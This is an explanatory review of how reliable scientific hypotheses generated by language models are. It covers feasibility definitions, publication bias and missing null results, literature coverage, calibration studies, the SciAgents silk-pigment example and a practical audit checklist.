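# Reliability of scientific hypotheses generated by language models

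## What makes a generated hypothesis reliable

A scientific hypothesis is a proposed answer to a question, stated before anyone knows whether it is right. Examples are "fish oil eases the symptoms of Raynaud's syndrome" and "this gene has no effect on growth", which is called a null hypothesis because it predicts no effect. Scientists have traditionally drawn hypotheses from reading, unexpected results and conversations with colleagues. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also produce them by the thousand at little cost, but testing even one can take a laboratory months. Scientists who turn to a model for ideas therefore need to know how far to rely on them. This involves judging whether a hypothesis is new, correct and testable, since it can be new but wrong, correct but already in a textbook, or sensible but impossible to test.

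### Language models, agents and retrieval

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. Developers train the network by showing it examples rather than writing rules, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The basic training task for a language model is to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers. A model trained this way can continue almost any text, including a request for ten hypotheses about battery electrolytes. But it keeps only the weights, not the texts, so it cannot look up where a claim came from when a user asks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems.

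Retrieval supplies information a model lacks by adding papers to its prompt, without changing its weights. Si, Yang and Hashimoto built a simple version for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Given a research topic, such as ways to reduce false statements by language models, the model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. It can search by keyword, look up a particular paper or fetch the references of one it has found. The program keeps the top 20 papers from each query and stops at 120. The model then scores every paper from 1 to 10 for relevance and interest, and the program picks ten of the best at random and places their titles and abstracts before the instruction to propose ideas.

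Other systems retrieve passages instead of abstracts. In one set-up in *Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025), the model receives the 20 snippets of about 500 words that best match a claim, and a date filter removes later papers so that the model cannot read the answer. Grounding means tying a claim to retrieved evidence that a reader can check. Retrieval makes grounding possible but does not guarantee it, because a model can still write something that the abstract in its prompt does not support. Retrieval also cannot supply information missing from the corpus, which is all the text a system draws on through training or search.

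The system that Si and colleagues built bases each query on the results of earlier ones. This makes it an agent, meaning a language model that acts in steps, calling tools and using their results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which also requires an agent to make plans to achieve goals and work with little or no human oversight. Work on hypothesis generation often uses "agent" more loosely, for systems that a scientist starts, steers and stops.

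### Five properties

Novelty means that nobody has stated or tested the hypothesis before. Truth means that the world is as the hypothesis describes it. Testability means that some possible observation would count against the hypothesis. This follows Karl Popper's idea that the content of a theory lies in what it forbids, which *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. Feasibility means that someone can run the test with the methods, materials, money and time available. Realisability means that people can make or do the thing proposed, such as a material or a treatment, under real constraints.

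A hypothesis can be novel, testable, feasible and true but still not realisable. Suppose a model generates the hypothesis that an epoxy resin full of ceramic platelets absorbs twice as much impact energy when the platelets are parallel as when they lie at random, and recommends that aircraft makers cast cabin floors from the parallel kind. No paper contains the idea. A laboratory can test it in a week by lining up the platelets with a strong magnet while the resin sets, then dropping a weight on a coin-sized disc and comparing the result with that for a disc with random platelets. Even if the parallel disc does absorb twice the energy, the floor is impossible to make, because no magnet of that strength has a gap wider than a few centimetres, and discs glued edge to edge break at the joints. The proposal would have been realisable if the model had suggested using the material for the washers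 under the floor's bolts instead.

Now keep the washers and spoil the other properties one at a time.

- **Novelty:** a doctoral thesis from 1994 reports the same drop test. The experiment works as well as before, but the laboratory has spent its week confirming someone else's result.
- **Truth:** cracks run easily between parallel platelets, and the disc absorbs half the energy instead of double. The wording of the hypothesis and the test are unchanged. Only the result differs, and the laboratory has learnt something from it.
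- **Testability:** the model writes that parallel platelets "improve resilience under favourable conditions" and never says which conditions are favourable. Whatever the weight does to the disc, a defender can say that the conditions were wrong.
- **Feasibility:** the model claims that the washers keep their advantage through forty years of flights, and no accelerated ageing test imitates the wear. A weak washer in year forty would refute the claim. Nobody can wait for it.

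These failures are also detected in different ways. A careful reader can recognise the untestable version from its wording alone. Finding out that the thesis is old requires a literature search, and spotting the problem with the magnet requires an engineer who knows magnets. Only dropping the weight can show that the hypothesis is false. The properties are not wholly independent. An untestable hypothesis has no feasible test, and if the only test requires making the whole object, an unrealisable hypothesis has no feasible test either. The usual example is a new compound that no chemist can synthesise.

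Nobody knows whether a hypothesis is true before it is tested, so studies that collect opinions ask about something else. Bao and colleagues asked researchers to rate the probability of hypotheses that models had generated from the researchers' own recent preprints. The scale ran from 1 (incoherent and very likely false) through 5 (an even chance) to 9 (very likely true even without a test). The instructions add that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", so a correct but surprising hypothesis can get a lower rating. They also asked about novelty, but only in terms of what the hypothesis adds to a short summary of the paper's background. The 1994 thesis would lower the washers' novelty rating only if the summary mentioned it or the rater happened to know of it.

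The same study offers some evidence that the distinctions matter in practice. Bao and colleagues trained models to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. Models trained only on novelty ratings picked the more feasible hypothesis 41 to 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

### What published studies mean by feasibility

Feasibility is the term that causes the most trouble. Bao and colleagues call a hypothesis empirically feasible when its variables are measurable and a scientist can picture the experiment, which is close to plain testability. Raters were to give the top mark to a hypothesis that states a clear relation between variables, including a null relation, and for which they could "readily envision experiments". The bottom mark was for variables that nobody could measure. Before rating anything, participants had to choose the more feasible of two practice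 hypotheses. One was that social conflict would persist even in a society whose members shared a single collective consciousness. The other, which was the correct choice, was that more practice in listening to English could improve high-school students' writing scores. The definition includes the word "implementable", but the rating guide doesn't mention cost, time or equipment, so a rater who followed it could give the forty-year washers a high mark.

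In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) require that a claim agree with established knowledge and that concrete experiments be able to support or refute it. Their example is the claim that drinking one extra glass of water a day lowers blood pressure. Under the preprint survey's rating guide, this claim would score near the top for feasibility, since anyone can count glasses and measure blood pressure. For Mohammadi and colleagues, the verdict depends on which trials exist and what they found. It can stay uncertain if the results are mixed or if the trials gave people litres of extra water rather than a glass.

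Their labels depend more on truth than their definition does. Many come from a dataset that Jansen and colleagues built from materials-science papers. A language model read each paper and wrote matched pairs of claims, one supported by the paper's results and labelled "true/feasible", the other false or clearly infeasible and labelled "false/infeasible". Jansen and colleagues combine truth and feasibility because they want a filter that directs a fixed experimental budget to hypotheses likely to succeed. Under these labels, however, the washer that cracks counts as infeasible, even though a laboratory tested it in a week.

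*Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (2026) uses a fourth meaning, in which a language model scores each idea from 1 to 3. A score of 1 means that technical or institutional barriers dominate, 2 means that the idea is plausible but carries serious risks in implementation or validation, and 3 means that it has a clear mechanism and a reasonable path to a test. This scale comes closest of the four to measuring realisability, and it is the only one likely to give the cabin floor a low score for lack of a magnet. The paper warns that the method is circular, since one language model is grading the output of others.

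Feasibility scores from these studies are therefore not comparable, and the differences matter when choosing a filter. Screening for agreement with established knowledge removes many bad ideas, but also any correct one that contradicts that knowledge. A filter that only requires an imaginable experiment keeps the bold ideas but also lets bad ones through.

### Swanson's fish oil and the robot scientist Adam

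People were looking for systematic ways to get hypotheses from the literature before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued, without having run an experiment, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. One group of papers connected fish oil with thinner blood, and another connected Raynaud's syndrome with blood that was too thick. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, no publication had connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. The method, called literature-based discovery, looks for cases where A (here, fish oil) affects B (blood viscosity) in one literature, B affects C (Raynaud's syndrome) in another, and nobody has asked whether A affects C.

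A clinical trial soon provided evidence on the question, and Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, took it as support for his approach. According to the trial's abstract, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the investigators randomly assigned 32 patients to fish oil or an olive oil placebo, cooled their hands and timed the onset of an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form without an underlying disease, 5 of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form, which accompanies other illnesses, did not benefit. The hypothesis was novel, a small trial could test it, and the treatment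 was already available in capsules. It was true for some of the patients it covered, though even this conclusion deserves some caution because the groups were small.

Unlike Swanson, who left the testing to others, the robot scientist Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own laboratory equipment, as King and colleagues reported in *The Automation of Science* in 2009. Adam studied orphan enzymes, which biologists believe are active in yeast without knowing which gene encodes them. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes to infer which gene might be responsible. It then grew a strain without that gene on selected nutrients and compared its growth with that of normal yeast. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes in this way, and the growth data supported 12 that had no previous evidence. Growth is indirect evidence, so for one enzyme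 the team purified the proteins from three candidate genes and tested them by hand, and all three results agreed with Adam's.

Six of Adam's 20 hypotheses were not new, although they were true, testable and feasible. The literature already contained strong evidence for them, but Adam treated the enzymes as unsolved because its database was incomplete.

Adam could only form hypotheses of the type "this gene encodes that enzyme", and its equipment was built to test them. Its designers had therefore settled testability and most of feasibility before the machine started. A language model has no such restriction. It can propose a drug, a social mechanism or a new alloy with equal fluency, and nothing ensures that a test exists. Many newer systems are what King calls agentic scientific systems, which plan and carry out research on a computer and need not interact with the physical world. A prominent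 example is Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses.

### From corpus to feedback

*Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* (Hasib, Jo and colleagues, 2026) draws a common workflow from a survey of 87 papers. A person poses a question and decides which literature and data the system may read. The system turns the question into queries, then retrieves and organises material, from which a model generates candidate hypotheses. A sorting stage compares the candidates with earlier work for novelty, screens them for feasibility and ranks what remains. Databases, simulations and statistical tests can cheaply eliminate some of these before a laboratory tests the rest, and the results are used to revise the next round of hypotheses or the search itself. A preprint of the survey, *A Process-Centric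 Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* (2025), covered 83 papers, of which 50 reached hypothesis generation and only 16 went on to testing. Hasib and colleagues identify the central bottleneck as turning a hypothesis into a test that someone can carry out. They also find that people still choose the problem, interpret the evidence and judge the risks.

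## Choosing and auditing the literature the system reads

Someone chooses what a system may read before it generates anything, and that choice limits what later steps can detect. Suppose four laboratories have cast washers from epoxy full of parallel platelets and seen them crack, but none has published the result. A model that has read every paper on toughened resins will find only reasons why the idea should work, and will propose it with good citations. A novelty check will pass the proposal because no paper mentions the idea, and a fifth laboratory will spend a week repeating the failed experiment.

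Source coverage is the share of relevant evidence, including failures and unpublished work, that a corpus contains. Coverage is poor in this example even though the system has read everything published.

### Missing null results

Researchers often don't publish null results, which are findings that an expected effect is absent. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several measurements of how often this happens. Franco and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation were never written up. In Fanelli's analysis of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, the share with positive results passed 80 per cent after 1999 and peaked at 88.6 per cent in 2005.

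A high share of positive results could mean that scientists choose good hypotheses. Registered Reports help to test this explanation because journals guarantee to publish them whatever the outcome. Scheel and colleagues compared 152 standard psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports and found that the share of positive results was 96 per cent in the standard papers and 44 per cent in the Registered Reports. Researchers choose the format themselves, and some may choose it for their riskier ideas, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 52-point difference.

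Unreported failures also distort comparisons between methods. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93 per cent claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims relied on a weak baseline. A language model that draws on these articles could therefore recommend machine learning too readily for new flow problems.

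### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, turns the imbalance into a number. The null result gap is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as positive, minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan calculates

0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

The 0.36 comes from the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies and confirmed about 36 per cent of them. The 0.92 is an assumption, but a plausible one given the 96 per cent that Scheel and colleagues counted. A replication can fail even when the effect is real, for instance if it has too few participants, so the true share of real effects may be above 0.36 and the gap between the two values smaller. Chauhan gives rougher values of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and asks readers to treat all of them as orders of magnitude.

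Both terms of the gap concern hypotheses that appear in the literature, so despite its name, it does not count missing null results such as the four laboratories' washers. A literature could omit ten thousand failed ideas and still have a gap of zero if everything it presented as positive was true and nothing true appeared as a failure. The gap helps a reader decide how far to trust a retrieved finding, but it provides little information about coverage.

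Chauhan then argues that a hypothesis generator widens the gap at three stages. Retrieval favours abstracts that support the query, the model turns mixed evidence into a confident account, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare hypotheses) rewards fluent, positive claims. Each stage gets a multiplier, and their product is the amplification index:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18.

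Nobody measured these multipliers in a working system. Chauhan set them by loose analogy with other research, and some of the analogies are poor. The retrieval figure is based partly on the finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. But that selection happens before a paper enters the corpus, so it is already part of the gap. The judging figure is based partly on GPT-4's tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, which does not favour positive hypotheses over negative ones. The generation figure has a better basis, a study in which model-written summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

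The paper also uses one symbol for both the product of the multipliers, 2.18, and that product times the gap, 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22. A difference between two proportions cannot exceed 1, and Chauhan explains the 1.22 as a sign of saturation rather than a probability. Even if a system presented every published psychology claim as positive, the first term would rise only from 0.92 to 1 and the gap from 0.56 to 0.64, an increase by a factor of 1.14 rather than 2.18.

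Chauhan defends the conclusion by trying lower multipliers. The product is 1.52 with multipliers of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, and 1.33 with 1.1 throughout. But the definition rules out multipliers below 1, so the index cannot describe a system that reduces the bias, such as one that searches for failed replications. The original value of 2.18 is therefore not a finding. Chauhan says the robust claim is qualitative, and it is a reasonable warning that these stages will probably worsen the bias unless designers give them null results and retractions.

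### Paywalls, abstracts and unwritten know-how

The system can also miss published evidence. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that Google's system relies on open-access papers, may miss critical earlier work behind paywalls, and systematically lacks access to negative results. They add that it may repeat erroneous or irreproducible findings from the papers it does read. They plan to add agents that trace each claim to a particular figure or dataset. This would make it easier to check whether the evidence supports a claim, but it would not recover papers the system never opened. If a paywalled paper contained evidence against a proposal, a scientist with access could quickly reject it, while the system might still rate it as promising.

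Some systems, such as the one Si and colleagues built, read only titles and abstracts. An abstract may report that a treatment worked but omit that it worked at one dose, in one strain of mouse, after two failed protocols. A model can then propose the treatment for conditions in which the full paper shows that it fails. Chauhan cites Duyx and colleagues' warning that negative findings are less likely to appear in titles, abstracts and keywords, so searches miss them. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work reporting that researchers also tend to leave little-studied genes out of titles and abstracts, even when those genes are significant in their own data.

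Supplying abstracts does not reliably improve answers either. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 language models on questions about human genes, some of them both with and without relevant abstracts in the prompt. One task was to name a gene's functions in the standard vocabulary of the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do. With abstracts, the models found fewer of the correct terms and produced more unsupported ones. This may be partly because they had to translate prose into a fixed vocabulary, which a hypothesis generator need not do.

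Some knowledge is never written down. Lee argues that senior scientists gain much of their judgement from years of failed attempts and pass it on through mentoring and conversation. For example, a technician may know that an experiment's magnet warms the resin and makes it set too early. A model without that knowledge can write a protocol that looks complete but fails the first time someone uses it.

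### Retracted and irreproducible findings

Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, according to Lee, and the Retraction Watch Database now has well over 50,000 entries. Researchers often keep citing retracted papers with approval. A model trained on a paper before its retraction keeps what it learnt, and a retrieval system can flag the retraction to the model only if its records include the notice.

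Many unreliable findings stay in the literature with no notice attached. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that an act of self-control leaves people with less of it for the next one. A system looking for ways to improve self-control would find the original claim, many supportive experiments and several review articles, and could easily propose a new intervention based on them. In 2016, a large preregistered replication across many laboratories found little support for the effect. A retraction filter does not catch such cases, because a failed replication is not a retraction. The problem extends to medicine. Begley and Ellis reported in 2012 that they could confirm the findings of only 6 of 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research (11 per cent).

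Automated reanalysis may eventually flag some weak papers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model reanalysed data from published studies and came within 0.05 of the original effect size for 24 per cent of them. A larger difference is hard to interpret, since the model may have analysed the data badly or just differently. It is a reason to read the paper closely, but not enough to justify deleting it from the corpus.

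### Heavily studied genes

An accurate corpus can still direct a model to the same few subjects. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* that most human genes have tens or low hundreds of publications, while a few have more than ten thousand. Phan and colleagues found that the knowledge of human proteins recorded in a database remained highly uneven from 2013 to 2022. The explanations they review are mostly social. Scientists prefer to work where they have skills, funders avoid unfamiliar proteins, and promotion committees want quick results.

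Language models show the same preference. In *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025) used 1,353 solved cases of rare genetic disease. They gave GPT-4 and several other models of its period each patient's symptoms and a list of up to 50 candidate genes, one of which caused the illness. On average, the models ranked genes higher when they had more submissions in ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their medical significance. This correlation could also arise without bias, since a gene that often causes disease will collect more submissions and will more often deserve a high rank. In Huang and colleagues' test of newer models, including GPT-5, accuracy was substantially higher for well-studied genes than for genes that still have provisional names, though the familiar names also contain clues to the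 answers.

The preference also affects which papers a model cites from memory. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. The models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers originally cited. Between 10.7 and 17.2 per cent of the models' sentences disputed or contrasted with earlier work, compared with 19 per cent of the human authors' sentences. A model that chooses its background reading from memory is likely to miss obscure papers that dispute earlier work.

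The resulting hypothesis includes a famous gene and a plausible mechanism but omits the neglected gene that is responsible. However, forcing a system towards neglected genes may produce hypotheses that are harder to test. Eswaran and colleagues found that little-studied genes tend to be less active and confined to fewer tissues. Some of the preference for famous genes therefore reflects how feasible the experiments are. Most of this evidence concerns genes, but a material with thousands of papers about it has the same advantage over one with ten.

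### Do models overestimate success?

Models that learn from a literature in which nearly all reported results are positive might predict success too often. Lee proposes testing this by giving models the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, asking for the probability of success, and comparing the answers with the outcomes. Lee expects the models to overestimate the probability of success but did not run the test.

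Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, ran a test similar to Lee's, asking four models whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. The models were slightly too pessimistic, with average forecasts between 66 and 71 per cent, when 75 per cent of the trials were completed. Completion is a poor measure of success, though, because a drug can fail in a completed trial, and only 16 per cent of the stopped trials in the wider dataset were listed as stopped for lack of efficacy or futility. Fezzi also found that the models, when shown only a trial's design, returned its exact registry number in 43 to 69 per cent of cases. Running Lee's version on old trials would therefore partly test the models' memory.

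Results from laboratory biology are similar. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models hypotheses such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in these cells", with up to 16 results from related experiments. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol stated probabilities that were too low on average. Half of the hypotheses were true by design, so a low starting estimate is sensible if true hypotheses are rarer in ordinary research. Both models also changed their estimates too much in response to single results. This could matter more than the starting estimate, because a model that starts low but overreacts may still end up too confident if almost every result in its corpus is positive.

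Whether language models underestimate or overestimate the effects of machine-learning ideas depends on whether the ideas are sorted by actual or predicted effect. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much each of 269 ideas would change a program's score. The slope of predicted against actual changes was 0.61 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and they concluded that models underestimate large changes. But a scientist choosing an idea has only the prediction, and so needs the slope of actual against predicted changes. Dividing the share of variance explained by the first slope gives this as 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 10 points, the real gain therefore averaged about 8, and for the other four models it averaged between 6 and 7. The models did not favour their own ideas.

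Studies in which models stand in for human participants show clear overestimates. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reviews work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects in published psychology experiments. However, models often produced larger effects than people did, and significant effects where the original studies had found none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same pattern. One would expect this from a model trained on a literature without null results, although imitating a participant is a different task from forecasting an experiment.

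These tests do not support the claim that models generally overestimate success. Publication bias may affect which hypotheses models generate more than it affects their stated probabilities. Bao and colleagues found that models rarely generate null hypotheses.

### Remedies and their evidence

The most direct remedy is to add the missing failures to models' training data. Toniato and colleagues (2025), whose work Lee summarises, did this with failed chemical reactions, and their language model then predicted reaction outcomes more accurately. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model on 32,000 hypotheses in each of three fields, half of them unsupported, and rewarded it for accurate probabilities. They scored it by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The best version scored 0.177,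 while the two commercial models did no better than 0.25. When the team trained a version on two fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell good hypotheses from bad, so training on failed chemical reactions will probably not teach a model much about genes. Both studies measured prediction, not whether the models proposed better hypotheses.

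A laboratory can give the system access to records of its own failed experiments, without training a model, by letting the system search the lab's notebooks. Bansal and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which records of past experiments improved models' predictions about changes to machine-learning code. Lee suggests first sorting the failures into those caused by a flawed method, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which. For example, if the resin set too early, the model should treat the record as a warning about the procedure and leave the hypothesis open, but if four sound washers cracked, it should count that against the hypothesis. Lee expects unsorted failures to help less, but has not tested this.

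To counter the model's preference for famous genes, Neeley and colleagues split the candidate genes at random into groups of five, had GPT-3.5 score each group, and averaged the scores over repeated splits. Accuracy rose in all three of their patient groups, most for long lists. Repeated shuffling addresses another bias they found, a preference for genes near the top of the list. It is less clear why it would remove the preference for famous genes, since the model could still favor them within each group of five.

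### An audit

The following checks need one research question, a list of everything the system retrieved for it, and a colleague who knows the field.

1. Before looking at the list, ask the colleague to name 20 papers that any good answer should take into account. Include some behind paywalls and at least five that report failures. Count how many the system found, and count the failures separately.
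2. Mark each retrieved paper as full text or abstract only. For the five papers that matter most to the hypothesis, read the methods and check that the claim holds under the conditions the hypothesis proposes.
3. Look up every retrieved paper in the Retraction Watch Database. For the same five papers, search for the title together with "replication" and "failed to replicate".
4. If the system ranks genes or materials, run it again with the candidates in a different order. Then replace their names with codes and supply the same evidence for each. A candidate that drops sharply without its name probably owed its place to fame.
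5. Add a record of one of the laboratory's own failed experiments to the corpus and ask the question again. If the system still proposes that experiment and does not mention the record, adding more failures will not help until someone fixes the retrieval or the prompt.
6. Ask the model for the probability of success of 20 experiments that the laboratory has finished but not published, so that it cannot remember the results. Compare the average forecast with the share that worked. With 20 experiments, a difference of 10 points could easily be chance, while one of 30 points is a good reason to distrust the model's confidence in that field.

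## How agents turn papers into hypotheses

The simplest way to generate a hypothesis is to put a few papers into a prompt and ask a model for an idea. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of about six related papers and told them to find a research gap and propose one idea. The answer consisted of a motivation, which explained what the papers leave open, and a method, which described "a concrete, feasible high-level approach".

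The word "feasible" is the only practical constraint in that prompt. The prompt does not include what equipment the reader owns, what the materials cost or how long the project may last, so the model's output can only reflect a guess about what is feasible. A user can supply such facts. For example, adding "our strongest magnet has a gap of four centimetres" to a prompt about toughened resins would provide a reason to reject a cabin floor made of parallel platelets, which six abstracts about resins would probably not do.

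### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a network of concepts joined by relations, such as "silk can be spun into membranes". *SciAgents* (Ghafarollahi and Buehler, 2024) uses a graph that a language model extracted from about 1,000 papers on biological materials. The program takes two concepts, chosen by the user or at random, and finds a chain of relations between them. Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then turn the chain into a proposal.

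1. The Ontologist defines the concepts and explains each relation.
2. Scientist 1 writes a hypothesis that must use every concept on the path. It also predicts the outcome, the mechanism and some unexpected properties, and compares the idea with existing materials.
3. Scientist 2 expands each part, adds numbers, formulas and processing conditions, and suggests simulations and experiments.
4. The Critic reviews the result and recommends improvements.

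The method resembles the one that led Swanson to fish oil, but his links were causal. Many links in the SciAgents graph are weaker, such as "possesses" or "includes", and a chain of those doesn't predict anything. For example, silk has many functions, colour is one such function in nature, and insects are colourful, but no property of silk follows from this.

An earlier version of the system took the shortest path between the two concepts. Ghafarollahi and Buehler switched to random paths, which pass through more concepts, because they expected the hypotheses to be more novel. But Scientist 1 must then find a use for every concept on the path, including those that add nothing but laboratory work.

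The agents consider practical constraints late in the process. Scientist 1 is told to be creative and give numbers, but its instructions don't mention cost, equipment or scale. In the version with a fixed order of agents, the Critic comes last, and its objections accompany the finished proposal. In a second version, a person can intervene at any stage, for instance to specify a material. One agent in that version also has a tool that scores novelty and feasibility, but it gets the score only after the agents have written the idea.

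*GraphAgents* (2026) describes a later system built to find substitutes for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals that regulators want to restrict. One of its agents extracts design parameters from the literature, so numerical requirements can influence the search. The full team of agents outperformed a single prompt, but that does not show that anyone can make the proposed substitutes.

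### From silk to dandelions

Ghafarollahi and Buehler follow one proposal in detail, starting from the concepts "silk" and "energy-intensive". The path between them runs through biocompatibility, self-cleaning and other concepts, returns to silk three times, and then reaches structural coloration, which is colour produced by fine structure, as on a butterfly's wing. Its last two links are that insects exhibit such colours and that "insects are energy-intensive". The second makes little sense by itself, but the Ontologist interpreted it as a statement about processes that involve insects, including silk production, and saving energy became a goal of the proposal.

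Scientist 1 proposed combining silk with pigments from dandelions. Dandelions do not appear on the path that Ghafarollahi and Buehler print, so the model seems to have added them from its training. It predicted a tensile strength of up to 1.5 gigapascals, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for ordinary silk, and an energy saving of about 30 per cent from processing below 50°C. The final 8,100-word document gives a pigment content of 0.1 to 1 per cent by weight, specifies genipin to cross-link the silk, and predicts that the damaged material will recover up to 80 per cent of its strength within 24 hours.

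Nobody had measured any of these properties. Scientist 1's instructions were to "be as quantitative as possible", so it would probably have given a figure for strength whether or not it had evidence for one. The Critic listed a lack of quantitative data among the proposal's weaknesses, which is fair even though the proposal contains many numbers.

Ghafarollahi and Buehler summarise the proposal in three tables. A laboratory working from them would still need to know several things.

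- Which pigment should it use? The tables name taraxasterol and luteolin, but taraxasterol is colourless. Luteolin is yellow, and it is also the main dye in weld, a plant that dyers used on silk for centuries. The tables nevertheless state that traditional silk needs synthetic dyes.
- What dissolves the pigment? The silk is supposed to stay in water of roughly neutral pH, in which both compounds barely dissolve.
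- How does the silk become liquid? The usual recipe dissolves the fibres in concentrated lithium bromide at about 60°C, which is above the proposal's limit. The tables suggest enzymes, which can strip the gum from silk fibres but leave the fibres solid.
- Is the product a fibre or a film? A strength of 1.5 gigapascals is ambitious for a fibre and far beyond the films that laboratories usually cast from dissolved silk.
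- What result would count as failure? "Up to 1.5" is compatible with a strength of 0.9.

The Critic's other objections, about nanoscale integration, scaling up, solvents and long-term stability, are reasonable but would apply to almost any new composite. In MIT's *Need a research hypothesis?* (2024), Buehler says that researchers should go to the laboratory "at the very end of the process", because experiments are slow and expensive. But talking to a silk chemist is quick and cheap, and would have exposed most of these gaps before the agents wrote 8,000 words.

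### Why the recipe goes missing

When a model builds a knowledge graph from papers, it discards most of the experimental detail. A paper might report that silk forms a good membrane at one concentration, in dry air, on a particular support, but the graph would keep only "silk can be spun into membranes". Abstracts also omit much of this detail. A model that combines such statements into a hypothesis has to recall the missing conditions from its training, invent them or leave them out.

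Training gives language models less of chemists' practical knowledge than one might expect. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing chemistry datasets lack records of the reasoning behind routine laboratory tasks. Experiments also have hidden variables, such as seasonal changes in a laboratory's air, which chemists mention only in private, if at all. The largest open collection of chemistry text contains about 75 billion tokens (fragments of text), while Llama 3, a general language model, was trained on 200 times as many.

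Connecting two concepts in a sentence is easy. "The layered structure of silk guides the self-assembly of dandelion pigments" sounds plausible, and so does the same sentence about beetroot pigments. A reader can quickly check any generated proposal by replacing the main ingredient with another of the same type and seeing which sentences still sound right. Those sentences contain no information about the ingredient. In the dandelion proposal, the chemical formulas would be wrong after the swap, but the claims about low-temperature processing, self-healing and stronger fibres would still sound right.

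### How often models bridge existing work

SciAgents is instructed to connect distant concepts. Chen and colleagues investigated whether models do this even without a graph. For each of 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, they had a language model extract the central idea and identify the earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then received those earlier papers and proposed their own ideas.

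Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted all the ideas by the type of gap they addressed. The seven types were contradictions, missing explanations, overly narrow assumptions, missing evidence, disconnected lines of work, risks of failure, and shortages of resources such as time or data. For example, a study of why parallel platelets let cracks spread would address a missing explanation. A proposal to combine the platelets with self-healing polymers, because nobody has connected the two fields, would address disconnected lines of work.

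Share of ideas classified as bridges:

| Source papers | Human ideas | Model ideas (range across nine models) |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,683 | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Machine learning (5,994) | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| *Nature Communications* (5,689) | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |

The bottom row is the best guide for laboratory scientists. The gap between the models and the human authors is smaller there, but every model still bridged more than twice as often as the humans did.

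Chen and colleagues also classified the methods. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main contribution of 5.1 per cent of human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of model ideas. When they reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34 per cent of the ideas from two of the models and 2 per cent of the human ones. It was "replace" in 0.9 per cent of those models' ideas and 9 per cent of the human ones. This difference probably affects feasibility, although they did not test that. Researchers who replace one component of a working experiment can keep the rest of the protocol, while those who integrate two fields may need equipment and skills from both and have to find out whether the two procedures are compatible.

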